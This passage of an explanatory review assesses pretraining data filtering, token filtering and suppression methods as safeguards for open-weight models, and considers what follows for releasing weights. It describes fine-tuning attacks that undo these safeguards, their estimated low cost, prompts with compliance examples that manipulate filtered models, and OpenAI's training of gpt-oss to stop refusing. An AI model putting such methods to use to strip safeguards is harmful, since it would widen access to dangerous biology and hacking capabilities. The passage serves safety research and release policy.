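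In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that an attacker who can find the right documents could simply read them, so the model would add little. O'Brien withdrew that argument in autumn 2026. He wrote that he can program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments, and that his earlier view was based too much on the chatbots of the time. He now thinks that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". A safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about dangerous material it is shown, and keep doing so after fine-tuning.

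O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model make two false versions of the sensitive papers, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one with drastic changes that repeatedly introduced school-level cell biology. They mixed these papers into the last phase of training. On multiple-choice questions, the models learned slightly more slowly under attack. On other tests, the false papers were more likely to raise the biology score than to lower it. They suggest that even false papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess. They had also produced the errors piecemeal, so the papers probably didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

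### Why filtering may work for facts but not for toxicity

Other researchers had found that removing harmful text could backfire. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Kenneth Li and colleagues (not the group that built WMDP) separately filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, then gave the models safety training. Both groups found that certain prompts sometimes manipulated the filtered models more easily than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

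O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation holds for propensities but not for precise knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request, and it requires no special facts. A model that has learned ordinary English already has the words for an insult, so deleting insults from the training data doesn't remove its ability to write one. But specific facts about a virus come from a small share of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily infer the facts from the rest of the data.

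To test the idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion weights, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models well. These results fit the hypothesis, but the models were small, and the contrast with biology comes from experiments that used different models, filters and tests. A stricter test would filter facts and toxicity from the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way.

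The hypothesis also depends on models being unable to work out the missing facts. Readers of O'Brien's forum post objected that a capable enough model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from the general science left in its training data. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too weak to show whether a more capable model could do this.

### Filtering single tokens

If a document about farming contains two sentences about disease, a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

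Token filtering uses a small classifier to mark medical tokens. The classifier reads each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. In one version, the model still sees the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, which was more effective, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's biology ability than document filtering.

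Rathi and Radford's most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text. To calculate it, they measured the filtered model's prediction error $L$ on medical text and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line below the smallest model they trained, because their models covered a much narrower range of computation than 7,000 to one.

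The slowdown measures how little medicine the model knows at release, not how much training an attacker would need to teach it. An unfiltered model learns medicine slowly, from passages scattered through a general corpus, while also learning grammar and everything else. An attacker starts with a model that already knows the language and much of the neighbouring science, and can train it on only medical text.

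Rathi and Radford separately measured recovery by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing the better form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. These gains are useful but far smaller than 7,000-fold. The computation needed to undo any of these safeguards also shrank relative to that spent on pretraining as the models grew.

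A model may not need to understand a subject in order to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise medical terms as unfamiliar, whereas toxic text consists largely of familiar words. That would help explain why filtering interferes with safety training for toxicity but need not do so for factual subjects.

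### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model without instruction on the removed subject, but does nothing to make the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the discarded text for that purpose. They also chose medicine as the subject to remove. First they filter out the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. In simplified form, that step is

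$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_F)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is its prediction error on the medical documents $\mathcal{D}_F$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training would subtract the last term. Adding it pushes the error up, and the ordinary steps in between repair much of the damage to other subjects.

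The training software normally keeps a running record of recent updates to guide the next one. Glarou and Jaggi found that the two kinds of step need separate records. With a shared record, the model appeared to know far less about medicine at release, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model's knowledge of biology also suffered much more.

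They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
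| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. With DETER, the largest model had almost the same error on general text as the unfiltered model of that size. It did worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions, but only slightly worse than the model with filtering alone. We don't know whether the trend continues in larger models, because the largest one tested is small by current standards and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

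These token counts are far below the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used, partly because the two studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had received no such fine-tuning. A model can get much closer to that endpoint by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning enough facts to pass an exam. Even after the DETER model passed the endpoint in their longer attacks, it was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model, although by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model.

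Even so, both figures are very small in absolute terms. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack averaged about 6,000 tokens each, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 340. The larger figure is 0.010% of the text used to pretrain the DETER model. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested, including their own, failed during their attacks.

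## What does it cost to undo these safeguards, and what follows for releasing weights?

The price of an attack in dollars is a better guide to whether an attacker can afford it than the number of training steps or tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates this price for *Deep Ignorance* from the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, which was about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips for four fine-tuning attacks. That is 34 chip-hours, or an average of 8.5 per attack. The estimate allows about 10 for an attack that changes all the weights, presumably because two of the four trained only small add-ons. At $5 per chip-hour, one such attack costs about $50.

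One could also read the 17 hours as the time for each attack, which would raise the price to $170. A rough check supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so an attack on 6.9 billion weights with 305 million tokens needs

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or 13 exaFLOPs. The protein study assumes that a comparable chip performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour, which gives between 10 and 11 hours.

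The $50 covers the attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, and they report that the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one when it ended. But they concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. At the same rate, an attack ten times as long would cost $500. The original attack would also cost $500 on a model with ten times as many weights, if that model needed the same number of tokens.

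### The price for protein models

The protein study, which the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others published in October 2026, measured directly what it takes to undo a safeguard. Proteins are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters, and biologists use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some of these models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

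The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

Filtering reduced performance on viral tasks more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but had no clear effect in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

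Filtering was less broadly effective than these averages suggest, because most of the damage fell on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. In the largest filtered model, the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse only for retroviruses.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. The table gives the cost of matching an unfiltered model of the same size, at the study's rate of $4 per chip-hour. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

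| Model size (weights) | Filling in hidden letters | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Recovery slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones. The study tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist.

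Larger models therefore take more training to attack, and the researchers suggest that this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That depends partly on whether the training needed for an attack keeps pace with pretraining. They report that recovery took a growing share of the pretraining tokens as models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the relative amount of training needed to undo a filter shrank.

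The protein evidence for a growing share is clear up to 650 million weights, but not beyond. The 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million one. Divided by that factor, its range for filling in hidden letters is 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, which includes the smaller model's range of 4.1 to 4.6, so the larger model may have needed no more tokens. The researchers also pretrained every size on the same 315 billion tokens. Developers usually give larger models more text, which would make the recovery a smaller share of the total. Glarou and Jaggi's results for medical text are closer to Rathi and Radford's, since undoing document filtering took no more tokens in their largest model than in their smallest.

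### Is data the real obstacle?

All these prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data may become the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts. Data on real weapons might be even harder to assemble than the WMDP documents, which are a fairly harmless substitute.

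The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend, however, because it includes the cost of exam questions that experts wrote, while the attack used only the collected papers. An attacker may not need all of the papers. About 16 papers' worth of text undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's tests on medicine, although they used an easier measure than answering questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to its effect on a model.

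For proteins, the argument mostly fails because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Some of the lost ability returned even without them. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

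Other evidence supports O'Brien and colleagues. When the protein researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that they couldn't easily learn about one family from examples of others. If so, restricting access to the most dangerous data could make a filter's effects last longer. OpenAI's researchers built biology training data to attack their own model, as described below, and judged that some of it took more expertise than a novice would have. But they generated part of the data with another AI model, and such help may make expertise less of a barrier.

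Getting the data is therefore a real obstacle for a novice who wants material that is secret or takes skill to prepare, but a much smaller one for a trained biologist or anyone whose subject public databases cover.

### What developers do

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and found that this substantially weakened its predictions about mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities that its developers had tried to limit. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning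 undid.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, for hazardous biology and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. It then attacked its own model before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, which is 20,000 times the price of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

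They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the biology version performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

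The version trained on hacking problems barely improved. Like o3, it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which the training did little to fix.

OpenAI's filtering had no visible effect on what the model knew. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar results in biology to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. Halving the use of a dataset still leaves half of it for a model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discarded every document it flagged. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could gain by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

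Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training, so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
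|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking draws on programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Casper and colleagues list separating such closely linked skills as an open problem for filtering.

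The cuts also seem to have come late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. If Moonshot made its cuts in that later stage, the model still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and the *Deep Ignorance* results don't apply to it. Moonshot's scores don't show how well the model would do after someone fine-tuned it on the missing material. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the weights in early November, so anyone can now try this.

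### What official bodies found

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says open weights let researchers around the world improve models and fix their flaws, but warns that a release can't be reversed.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Moonshot was offering it online but had not yet released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The testers had to switch off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, but an attacker would have had little to undo in Kimi K3.

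Kimi K3 was considerably weaker than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. Their assessment makes no recommendation about releasing the weights.

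Closed models' lead over open ones is also shrinking. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK institute found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### When should a developer release the weights?

Some researchers argue that a developer should find out what a model can do without its safeguards before releasing it, because a release is permanent. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards its "safety gap". They estimate dangerous capabilities by multiplying the model's WMDP score by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. In two families of models with up to 405 billion weights, the gap widened as the models grew. As of mid-2025,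 they found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models in this way.

The measure is crude, since a model that guessed every answer but complied with every request would score 25%. It also suits refusal training better than data filtering, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. To test a filtered model fairly, a developer would have to fine-tune it on the missing subject and then give it relevant documents, the combination that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. If doing this costs an attacker tens of dollars in computing, a developer can't count on the filter to stop anyone who has the data and some skill.

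Others ask how much a release adds to the tools people already have. This marginal risk may be small even for a capable model, and withholding the model would sacrifice real benefits. Casper and colleagues cite wider research and less concentrated power as benefits of release. They note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. On most of their biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They had not fine-tuned the rival models as they had gpt-oss, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

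The difficulty with this standard is that each new release can raise the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking decisive. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The two standards give very different results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts lowered its hacking score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it, so by that comparison the release added nothing. But the score was still more than double that of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had introduced three months earlier.

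Henderson and colleagues hoped that technical safeguards would make it easier to decide whether to release weights, by letting developers share a model's benefits while making its misuse harder. Qi and colleagues warn that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is, as happened with TAR. A developer who trusts such a safeguard might then publish weights it would otherwise have kept private.

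Whether a safeguard that costs $50 or $80 to undo should affect the decision to release weights depends on whom the developer is worried about. It may stop someone who can download a model but can't collect data or run a fine-tuning job. It offers little protection against a well-funded group, and one skilled person can share an altered model with everyone else.

Developers also have options between full release and none. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. The protein researchers suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. They also describe a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model during pretraining. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users.
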